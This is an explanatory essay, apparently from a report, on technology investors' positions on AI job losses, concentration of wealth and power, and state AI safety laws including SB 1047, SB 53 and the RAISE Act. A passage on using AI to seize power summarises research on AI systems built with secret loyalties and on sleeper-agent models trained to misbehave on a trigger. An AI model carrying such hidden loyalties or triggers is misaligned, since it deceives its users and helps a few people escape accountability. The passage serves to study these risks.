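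If AI can do the new work too, at the same $10,000 per job, the customers' $800,000 buys 80 jobs' worth of repairs and child care. Demand has grown enormously, as Andreessen predicts, but nobody will pay a former bookkeeper more than $10,000 to do any of that work. Even though the amount of work isn't fixed, the bookkeepers are still much poorer unless the prices of what they need fall as far as their pay.

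Andreessen writes that if AI replaced all existing labour, prices would fall almost to zero and new industries would employ "as many people and AI as they could". This assumes that the new industries would have some reason to hire people at good wages.

People might keep jobs that AI could do for two reasons. Customers may prefer a person, as many do for live music or the care of a small child. AI may also be too scarce to do everything. If an hour of computing power earned $200 designing drugs, its owner wouldn't use it to keep accounts for less, so bookkeepers could still charge up to $200 for the work it would have done. But this second protection weakens as computing power becomes cheaper, which is what promises of abundance are about. The economist Anton Korinek, one of the critics in Fortune (2026), takes seriously a future in which human labour is optional.

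Pointing out the lump-of-labor fallacy refutes one bad argument for mass unemployment, but not a better one. The dispute is about whether AI will remain worse or scarcer than people at enough kinds of work to keep them employed.

George bases this prediction mainly on history. Farming fell from about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century to about 2% in 2017, without permanent mass unemployment. The country lost about a million bookkeepers to spreadsheets but gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. According to Fortune, Ben Horowitz made a similar point about AI, which he said has been improving since at least 2012 without the predicted job destruction.

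These examples are good evidence that economies create new work, but weaker evidence about what happened to the people who lost the old work. George argues that former travel agents found jobs elsewhere because, after adjusting for age, about the same share of Americans has a job now as in 2000. But there were far too few travel agents to noticeably change that figure, even if many of them never worked again. He also reports that average pay at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the national average between 2000 and 2025, but this may be partly because the worst-paid agents left. A tractor could not learn the factory job that a farmhand moved to, whereas companies like Mechanize aim to build an AI system that could.

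### Forecasts of large losses

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. That would badly hurt new graduates even if the economy grew quickly.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the next month that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that more productive companies hire more people. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the idea of a society living on government benefits as a left-wing fantasy. Andreessen had published his answer two years earlier, and George's essay updated it.

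Huang's reply doesn't fully address the warning, because a company could become more productive and hire more people overall while taking on fewer beginners. Both men also had something to sell. Huang's company supplies the chips, and a warning that AI can do half of all junior office work implies that Anthropic's product is very capable.

Vinod Khosla and Elon Musk expect even larger job losses than Amodei did. They differ from him mainly in tone, presenting the end of most work as something people could enjoy if they had another income.

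### Who would pay, and who would decide

Khosla's usual remedy is a universal basic income. In October 2025 he also suggested that the US government take a 10% stake in every public company and share the proceeds. Musk prefers the phrase "universal high income", which he used in a conversation with the British prime minister in November 2023. He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone could live well without a job. He has said much more about the size of this income than about whose taxes would fund it.

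Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, about a sixth of Mechanize's estimate for US wages. The 10% government stake in public companies that Khosla proposes would cover only a small part of a serious loss. If AI moved half of US wages, $9 trillion a year, from workers to the owners of those companies, the stake would earn the government at most $900 billion of it. That is about $2,600 for each American, compared with average lost wages of about $26,000. Taxes on profits would raise more, and lower prices would make each payment go further.

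The phrase "universal high income" describes a result and leaves out the politics, though Khosla has at least said that politics will determine whether people share in the gains from AI. Congress would set the amount, and a later Congress could cut it. People who live on a public payment have only their votes to protect it, whereas employees can threaten to leave or strike if their pay is too low.

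National schemes would also exclude workers abroad. An American basic income, for example, would pay nothing to programmers in Bangalore who lost their jobs to an American AI firm. India exports about $240 billion in IT services each year, according to Foundation Capital, and Bek tells founders to start with outsourced work of this kind.

Investors have funded some research on basic income. Y Combinator started a project on it in 2016, when Sam Altman was the company's president. The resulting trial gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people in a comparison group. That suggests such payments don't make most people stop working, but it can't show what happens when little work is available.

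### What payroll records show

The most closely watched evidence of job losses is a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll provider ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then compares employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

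There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in the exposed occupations, there were now 89, when there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace. The shortfall is therefore 19%. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. (The first version of the study reported 13% because it used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting whole firms.)

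Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, with little change in how many left. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Where they use it more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that is written down, which is most of what a new graduate has, and worse at what people learn from experience. If so, firms that stop hiring beginners may later run short of experienced staff.

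None of this proves that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education that occupations require, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The sample also contains too many large firms and AI-exposed occupations to represent the whole country. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the estimates that adjust for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains part of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

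The Budget Lab at Yale University published a more reassuring result in October 2025. Using the US government's monthly household survey, its researchers found that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than when computers and the internet arrived, and that part of the change had begun before the release. The lab found stability again in April 2026, Fortune reports.

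The Stanford and Yale findings are compatible. If a firm hired five experienced programmers instead of five beginners, the mix of occupations would stay the same. The affected group is also small. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would amount to about 0.6% of all jobs, which ordinary hiring elsewhere could easily hide.

George reported most of this evidence fairly in May 2026. He called the findings about entry-level jobs a "notable exception" to a picture of no overall change, but suggested in a footnote that those jobs were recovering, partly on the grounds that unemployment among young software engineers had returned to its trend. The Stanford update three months later found that the wider gap was still growing. The data so far do support him and Huang on overall employment. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, but by mid-2026 only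 the part about beginners had much support.

### Ignored, recast or left to others

Some critics think the industry talks about job loss too much. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) calls the argument over how many jobs AI will destroy a "decoy" that draws attention away from the power AI's backers are accumulating. It also argues that companies cite AI to justify ordinary restructuring and moving work abroad. The claim about restructuring is testable, and if it is right, some layoffs blamed on AI would have happened anyway. The decoy claim is harder to test, because investors who kept quiet about jobs would look just as guilty. Job losses can also be real even if the debate about them is a distraction.

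Investors have acknowledged job loss. Those looking for companies to fund present it as an opportunity and treat the lost wages as the size of the market. Investors have mostly left the remedy to others. Mechanize's founders point to government welfare, and Khosla and Musk to payments that legislators would have to approve. George says Andreessen Horowitz is proud to support retraining, which is at least the firm's own commitment, but he gives no amount. Judged by the signs that a risk is taken seriously, the response consists of a little money, a lot of talk and no binding rules.

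The job losses in the Stanford data are also easy to leave for others to address, because they fall mostly on people whom companies never hired. Nobody can name the graduates who would have had these jobs. Techno-optimists recognize this problem in medicine, where they complain that regulators overlook the patients a delayed drug would have saved because nobody can name them.

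## Concentration of wealth and power

If employers replace staff with AI, some of the money they used to pay in wages goes to the owners of AI firms. Investors and their critics both warn that AI could concentrate power, but they often mean different things by it.

### Three meanings

A market is concentrated if a few firms make most of the sales. Regulators often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market split equally among ten firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. US regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

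Wealth is concentrated if a few people own most of it. A monopoly owned by the pension funds of ten million workers can leave wealth less concentrated than ten competing firms owned by a few billionaires. Breaking up a company therefore doesn't necessarily make its owners poorer. John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, because he kept shares in the pieces.

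Political power is concentrated when a few people can decide for everyone else and nobody can overrule or remove them. A government could use AI to concentrate power in this way even if it bought its systems from a dozen competing suppliers.

In a June 2023 essay for a16z, Marc Andreessen responds to the fear that AI will concentrate wealth by arguing that owners earn the most by selling to everyone. His example is Tesla, which used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars, but he adds that this made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. This is an argument about markets, in which customers can gain a great deal while a few people become very rich. If a billion people each paid $100 a year for an AI service worth $1,000 to them, they would keep 90% of the value, and the company would still take in $100 billion a year.

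The gains may also be uneven between countries. O'Neill and colleagues note that AI supply chains rely heavily on insecure data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in richer ones capture the value.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen is more worried about concentrated markets, which he blames on regulation. He borrows the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists", named by the economist Bruce Yandle in 1983. In Fortune's (2023) summary of Andreessen's version, Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was immoral, and bootleggers supported it because they could then sell alcohol illegally at a large profit. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if safety rules kept out their competitors.

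Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win even when the Baptists are right. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and says the same banks are now much larger. He therefore proposes that governments let both big companies and start-ups build AI freely, but stop the big ones from forming a "government-protected cartel".

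*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) sets out a political programme for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". It argues that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by lobbying for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The mechanism is plausible because many compliance costs are roughly fixed. A $2 million legal bill is a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.002% of the budget of a company that spends $100 billion. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), says in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that some of its AI companies consist of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training.

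a16z has used the argument against many kinds of rules. It said that laws forcing AI companies to disclose information would be unconstitutional and uniquely harmful to start-ups, according to Axios' *Little Tech Counters AI Transparency Mandates* (2025). a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* extends the argument to advocacy groups, saying that their financial backers often want to slow down competitors.

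A rule isn't necessarily bad because someone would profit from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms, for example, profit from fire codes. The same objection about profit also applies to people who oppose rules, since an investor in AI start-ups gains if nobody regulates them. Karpf made roughly this complaint in the title of *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). Checking whom safety rules cover is a more useful way to find out whether they protect large companies.

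### Who has to comply

California's SB 53, from September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act are the best-known state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose their heavier duties only on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Company | Duties under both laws |
|---|---|
| Only builds products on other companies' models | None |
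| Trained a frontier model, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Trained a frontier model, revenue above $500 million | All of these, plus a public safety framework and regular risk assessments |

The legislators intended this division. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further by charging large developers for the regulator's costs and applying its fines only to them. The New York law does not cover a seven-person start-up that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

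These laws are therefore poor examples for the bootlegger argument. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that proposals in California and New York burden even small developers, but the current laws put most of the burden on companies such as OpenAI and Google.

The complaint was stronger against earlier drafts. New York's original version relied on the computing power used in training, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment replaced that test with the revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that revenue was a better test, but its argument may not have caused the change. New York also wanted to match California, whose law the amended act "closely tracks", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

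One of the firm's three remaining objections is that a start-up can grow past $500 million in revenue quickly. Appenzeller and his colleague Matt Perault cite a company that reached a "run rate" of $500 million in about 15 months. A run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this company was earning about $42 million a month. If its revenue had risen steadily from zero, it would have earned only about $220 million in its first twelve months. Since the laws count revenue from the previous calendar year, even if the company had started in January, it would not face the heavier duties until its third year at the earliest, when it could probably afford a lawyer.

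Another objection is that any fixed computing threshold is a "time bomb", because chips keep improving. Appenzeller says that one Nvidia H100 chip can do about four quadrillion operations a second. At that speed, it would need about 790 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. He also says that chips became 1,000 times faster over the past decade. If that happened again, one chip could train a "frontier model" in about ten months. A hobbyist who did this would have to send California a short report, but would still be far below the revenue threshold. California's technology department must also review the definitions every year from 2027.

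The third objection is harder to dismiss. Many start-ups take an open model, which anyone can download, and train it further. Both laws count the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes, so it is unclear when such a start-up becomes a frontier developer. The start-up may not know how much computing the original developer used.

### Chips, clouds and contracts

Chilson (2025), from the Abundance Institute, told a House subcommittee that policymakers could best increase competition in AI by removing existing regulatory barriers and resisting new ones. Many critics of the industry think a few companies would dominate anyway, because few others can pay for chips and data centres. Most AI labs rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns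 that if the government waits too long, large technology companies could extend their market power across the AI industry. It recommends more competition among suppliers of computing power.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published detailed evidence about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which its staff had obtained using the agency's legal powers. The cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit the lab's dealings with others. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services.

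The FTC staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers, leave other developers short of chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two Republican commissioners dissented from part of the report, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chairman three days later.

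Antitrust authorities have since done little to change who owns the labs. In March 2025 Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI did not amount to a merger it could investigate. That month the US Justice Department, which had already proved that Google illegally monopolised online search, dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed.

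AI Now Institute's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* focuses on the government as a customer and ally of large companies. It argues that OpenAI, Oracle and Meta want long-term relationships with the Trump administration to build data centres and gain market share. It also cites a *Wired* report that the administration removed FTC blog posts about AI published under Lina Khan, a chair known for challenging monopolies. Many of the posts were about open-source AI, which Andreessen Horowitz also supports.

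### Circular deals

A deal is circular if a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips. In October, the chip-maker AMD had instead given its customer OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

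A chip-maker can buy shares in an AI lab cheaply if the lab spends the money on the chip-maker's chips and no one else would have bought them. For example, if it invests $10 billion and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make, the chip-maker gets $10 billion of shares for $3 billion. When chips are scarce, another customer would have paid $10 billion for them, so the shares cost the full price.

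Circular deals could concentrate the market if suppliers give the labs they partly own priority for scarce chips. A new lab without a wealthy supplier behind it would have to raise cash and wait for chips. Circular deals also tie the companies' fortunes together, so one lab's failure could hurt its suppliers and their other customers.

But the same deals can spread power. Anthropic already bought computing from Amazon and Google, and adding Microsoft made it less dependent on either. OpenAI's order gave AMD a better chance of competing with Nvidia. Whether the deals spread power depends on whether a lab can still leave a supplier, which is set by contracts that outsiders mostly can't read.

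### Investors on both sides

Some venture investors want much tougher treatment of large technology companies. Garry Tan of Y Combinator told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that concentrated power in big technology companies had severely limited innovation. In *The New Octopus*, Tan compares these companies to the railway that once dominated California by owning the tracks everyone needed. His example is Beeper, a Y Combinator start-up that let people use Apple's iMessage on other phones until Apple cut it off.

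Tan's firm also filed a brief in the Google search case that described a "kill zone" around Google, where investors hesitate to fund start-ups that might compete with it. Merger regulators would not notice this harm, because the competing company never exists. Tan wants large platforms to open their systems to competitors and would consider breaking them up only if they refused for years.

Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups. Large companies are often the best buyers when a fund sells its stakes. But if they buy the start-ups that might have challenged them, the market becomes more concentrated.

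Andreessen Horowitz profited from a deal between Google and Character.AI, a chatbot start-up in which the firm had led a $150 million investment in 2023. In August 2024, a month after the Little Tech agenda appeared, Google hired the start-up's founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and buy out its investors. Because Google did not buy the company itself, there was no ordinary merger to review. That November, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement on AI policy with the heads of Microsoft, one of the large companies that the Little Tech agenda was meant to oppose.

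Venture firms also own shares in the leading labs.

| Investor | Labs it has invested in | Position on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Fears a cartel protected by regulation and supports open models |
| Founders Fund | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) | Its co-founder Peter Thiel fears a world government |
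| Khosla Ventures | OpenAI | Its founder opposes releasing the most advanced models openly |
| Y Combinator | OpenAI | Supports making Google and Apple open their platforms |

Sequoia has backed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Venture firms seldom disclose how large their stakes are, but even a small stake in a lab can be worth more than stakes in many start-ups. A 1% stake in a lab worth $800 billion is worth as much as 10% stakes in 800 start-ups worth $100 million each. New York's law may reveal a little more, since it requires large, privately held developers to tell the regulator who owns 5% or more.

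Some investors' positions match their holdings closely enough to suggest self-interest. Vinod Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. In March 2024 he asked whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen, whose firm had just led an investment in the open-model company Mistral, accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Y Combinator's position also suits OpenAI. An OpenAI executive testified in the Google case that access to Google's search data would improve ChatGPT.

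However, investors may have bought these shares because they already held these views. Andreessen Horowitz has also continued to defend open models while owning part of OpenAI, for example in *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, by the firm's chief legal officer. A firm with stakes in both open and closed models can profit whichever succeeds.

### Are other risks a distraction?

Vertesi and colleagues think the public debate about AI mostly overlooks this web of investments. They borrow the idea of "network-making power" from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. It means the ability to decide who is connected to whom and on what terms. They argue that executives, investors and cloud companies have this power in AI because they control the exchange of money, chips and data-centre space. Restraining one company achieves little, because the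 others can route business around it.

They call a debate a "decoy" if it draws attention away from this network while helping it grow. A decoy need not be deliberate, and critics of the industry can create one by accident. Besides the argument over job losses, they describe four:

- **Safety:** if AI might destroy humanity, the companies building it can present themselves as the best people to prevent that.
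- **Regulation:** rules about AI products leave ownership and finance alone, and large companies help to write them.
- **Inevitability:** if advanced AI is certain to arrive, risky investments in it seem necessary.
- **Definitions:** while people argue about what AI really is, companies can apply the label to whatever attracts money.

Like Andreessen, Vertesi and colleagues are suspicious of large companies that ask for regulation, as Sam Altman did in May 2023 when he urged the Senate to create an agency to license AI developers. But they disagree about the remedy. Vertesi and colleagues suggest stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains, whereas Andreessen and Horowitz say that taxing gains before investors sell would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital.

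The decoy thesis is hard to test because almost any behaviour can fit it. Its proponents can interpret a company's support for safety rules as an attempt to entrench itself, and opposition to those rules as a way to distract people from more important issues. But the thesis does imply some things that could turn out to be false.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 people were shown different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe simply distracts the public from other harms. It doesn't rule out an effect on legislators or journalists, who have limited time, and the experiments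 didn't focus on who owns AI companies.

Two AI safety laws also address concentration, which would be surprising if safety were a decoy. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give researchers an alternative to the big cloud companies, and New York's safety law requires labs to disclose who owns them. Both provisions are modest. A stronger test would compare legislatures that spent a lot of time on AI safety with similar ones that didn't, to see whether the first group did less about market power.

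### Using AI to seize power

Some researchers who work on catastrophic risk also study concentration of political power, which weakens the claim that safety is a decoy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research non-profit Forethought ask how a small group could use AI to take over a country.

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and these people can refuse. If AI systems could do this work, they argue, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could have sole access to abilities, such as planning cyberattacks, that let them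 overpower everybody else.

No one has carried out such a coup, and the most extreme versions require AI that can replace much of an army. Secret loyalties in AI models are less speculative. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers and others trained models to misbehave when given a particular cue, and the behaviour survived standard safety training.

Several technology investors fear concentrated political power, but mostly in the hands of governments. Andreessen warns about the Chinese Communist Party and Thiel about a world government. Davidson and colleagues also worry about the heads of AI companies, whom investors pay to succeed. Khosla acknowledges that danger but considers Xi Jinping a greater one.

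Among investors, Jaan Tallinn has come closest to funding work on the problem. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, added separate tracks for freedom and fairness to its main grant round. Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration (d/acc) is another response.

Open models and many competing labs, which Andreessen Horowitz argues for mainly on economic grounds, would also make it harder for one group to have sole access to powerful AI. They wouldn't prevent a secret loyalty inside a system that a government had already bought. Davidson and colleagues want labs to let outsiders audit their models for such loyalties. Investors with seats on a lab's board could ask for these audits without any new law, but no leading venture firm appears to have done so publicly.

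## Catastrophic risk

Technology investors paid for much of the early work on catastrophic risks from AI, though they have funded little work on the concentration of power. In the 2000s, few universities or governments treated superhuman AI as a danger, and the people who did relied heavily on donors who had made their money in technology. Some of those donors also financed the companies that now build the most powerful models.

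### Who paid for the early work

Peter Thiel made his first fortune at PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In February 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), and in May 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund, according to liveforever.club's *Thiel Foundation*. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts his foundation's total at $1,627,000.

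| Funder | Source of wealth | Recipient | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | PayPal, Facebook | MIRI | $1.6 million in total | From 2006 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | MIRI | $1.6 million in total | By April 2026 |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | January 2015 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy | Facebook | MIRI | $15.9 million in total | By April 2026 |
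| Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Mostly technology | Anthropic, as investors | $124 million | May 2021 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Cryptocurrency | Anthropic, as an investor | About $500 million | April 2022 |

MIRI's totals for Tallinn and Open Philanthropy include matching funds that their gifts brought in, so they may overstate what each gave.

Musk gave his $10 million after the Puerto Rico meeting. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research projects to share about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The grants went mainly to university researchers, which helped make the subject respectable in computer science departments. In December Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI, then a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, but they delivered only part of the money.

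Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the largest donors. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a single grant to MIRI in October 2017, worth $3.75 million over three years. That is more than twice what Thiel gave in total.

Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly rivaled them. His FTX Future Fund committed about $160 million in 2022 to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of stealing customers' money. Some researchers had to return grants or find other work. In 2024, the bankruptcy estate sold his shares in the AI lab Anthropic for about $1.3 billion.

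Anthropic's first investors were unusual. Tallinn, who led the round, and Moskovitz had both spent years funding research on how AI might go wrong. They could hope that a lab run by people worried about those risks would be safer than its competitors. But Anthropic also gave OpenAI another strong competitor, and competition is one of the main reasons labs give for not slowing down.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the harms of automated systems, argues that extinction is a convenient risk for investors to worry about. Either AI stays controllable and profits are safe, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. This fits the worked example of the fund that refused a safeguard, where a disaster cost the fund no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. But the argument leaves out the cost of prevention. A law that delays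 a model by six months reduces profits even if the model would have been harmless, and investors fought hard against such a law in 2024.

### Why Thiel changed his mind

MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation among its past contributors. Müller and Spielkamp note that Thiel thinks technology, including AI, is stagnating and fears a world government would hold it back further. A ban on a dangerous technology works only if it applies everywhere, so he expects frightened people to accept a global authority to enforce one. Nobody could move abroad to escape that authority, and it could stop progress for good.

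In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, Thiel put this in terms of Christian prophecy. According to *The Washington Post*, which obtained recordings, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Thiel had helped to fund, as an example.

A worldwide halt would need inspectors with power over every large data centre, so the fear of a world government is a reasonable objection to it. That fear is a much weaker objection to making a company in California test its models. The claim about stagnation has held up poorly, at least for AI, because by 2026 AI systems were helping to build their own successors.

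### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if a developer had spent more than $10 million modifying them.

The developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and take reasonable care to stop it from causing "critical harm". That included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. If tests had shown that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer would have had to add effective safeguards or withhold the model. The state's attorney general could have sued if it did neither.

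In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, summarised most of the safeguards in SB 1047 as having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That summary is a little too mild, because the bill would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

### The claim that founders could go to jail

In June 2024 Y Combinator published a letter against the bill, signed by more than 100 start-up founders. It warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz gave similar warnings.

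The version then before the legislature required developers to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they had followed the rules. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false. A founder might have committed perjury by inventing test results, but not by testing a model honestly and misjudging it. The claim was therefore false as the letter put it. Wiener said so in a public reply in July and accused both firms of spreading inaccurate statements.

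That August, legislators removed the perjury clause anyway. They also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the amended bill put a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency instead of creating a new one, and the governor and legislature would appoint its nine members. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and later judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

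OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Musk, who called it a tough decision. So the bill didn't simply divide investors from everyone else, and two of the largest AI companies disagreed about it.

### Which objections were sound

The complaint about open models had the most substance. A company that lets people download a model can't switch off their copies, and others can strip out its safeguards cheaply. Early versions of the bill seemed to require developers to be able to shut down those copies anyway. The final version required them to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). But a developer would still have had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions didn't cause critical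 harm. Some companies might have stopped releasing their best models, which would have hurt start-ups that build on them. The bill was meant to keep models from being released if they could help someone make a biological weapon.

Critics also said that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for a frontier model. That was true, although courts have applied the same standard to new products for more than a century. The first few companies would have faced uncertainty and the legal fees that come with it.

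The claim that SB 1047 would crush small companies was weaker. The bill would have placed almost no direct duties on most start-ups, though Andreessen and Horowitz wrote in July, while the legislature was considering it, that bad government policy had become the number one threat to them. A start-up that can spend $100 million training one model isn't small in any ordinary sense.

### The governor's reasons

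Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a "false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

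Newsom's main reason for vetoing the bill was that it covered too few models. He was right that cost is a crude measure of danger, since a $20 million model trained on biological data might be a greater threat than a $200 million chatbot. The obvious remedy is to cover the smaller model too, but that would put more start-ups under the law, and investors had argued that the bill already reached too many companies.

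In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he also mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, and opened his case by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In a statement thanking him, the California Chamber of Commerce gave the state's leading position in AI as its reason for opposing the bill (CalChamber (2024)). Investors may have persuaded Newsom that the industry would suffer, but so may OpenAI, Google or the several California members of Congress who asked for a veto.

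Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He added that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. In a June 2025 report, they recommended that labs disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 largely on that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December.

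| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
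| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

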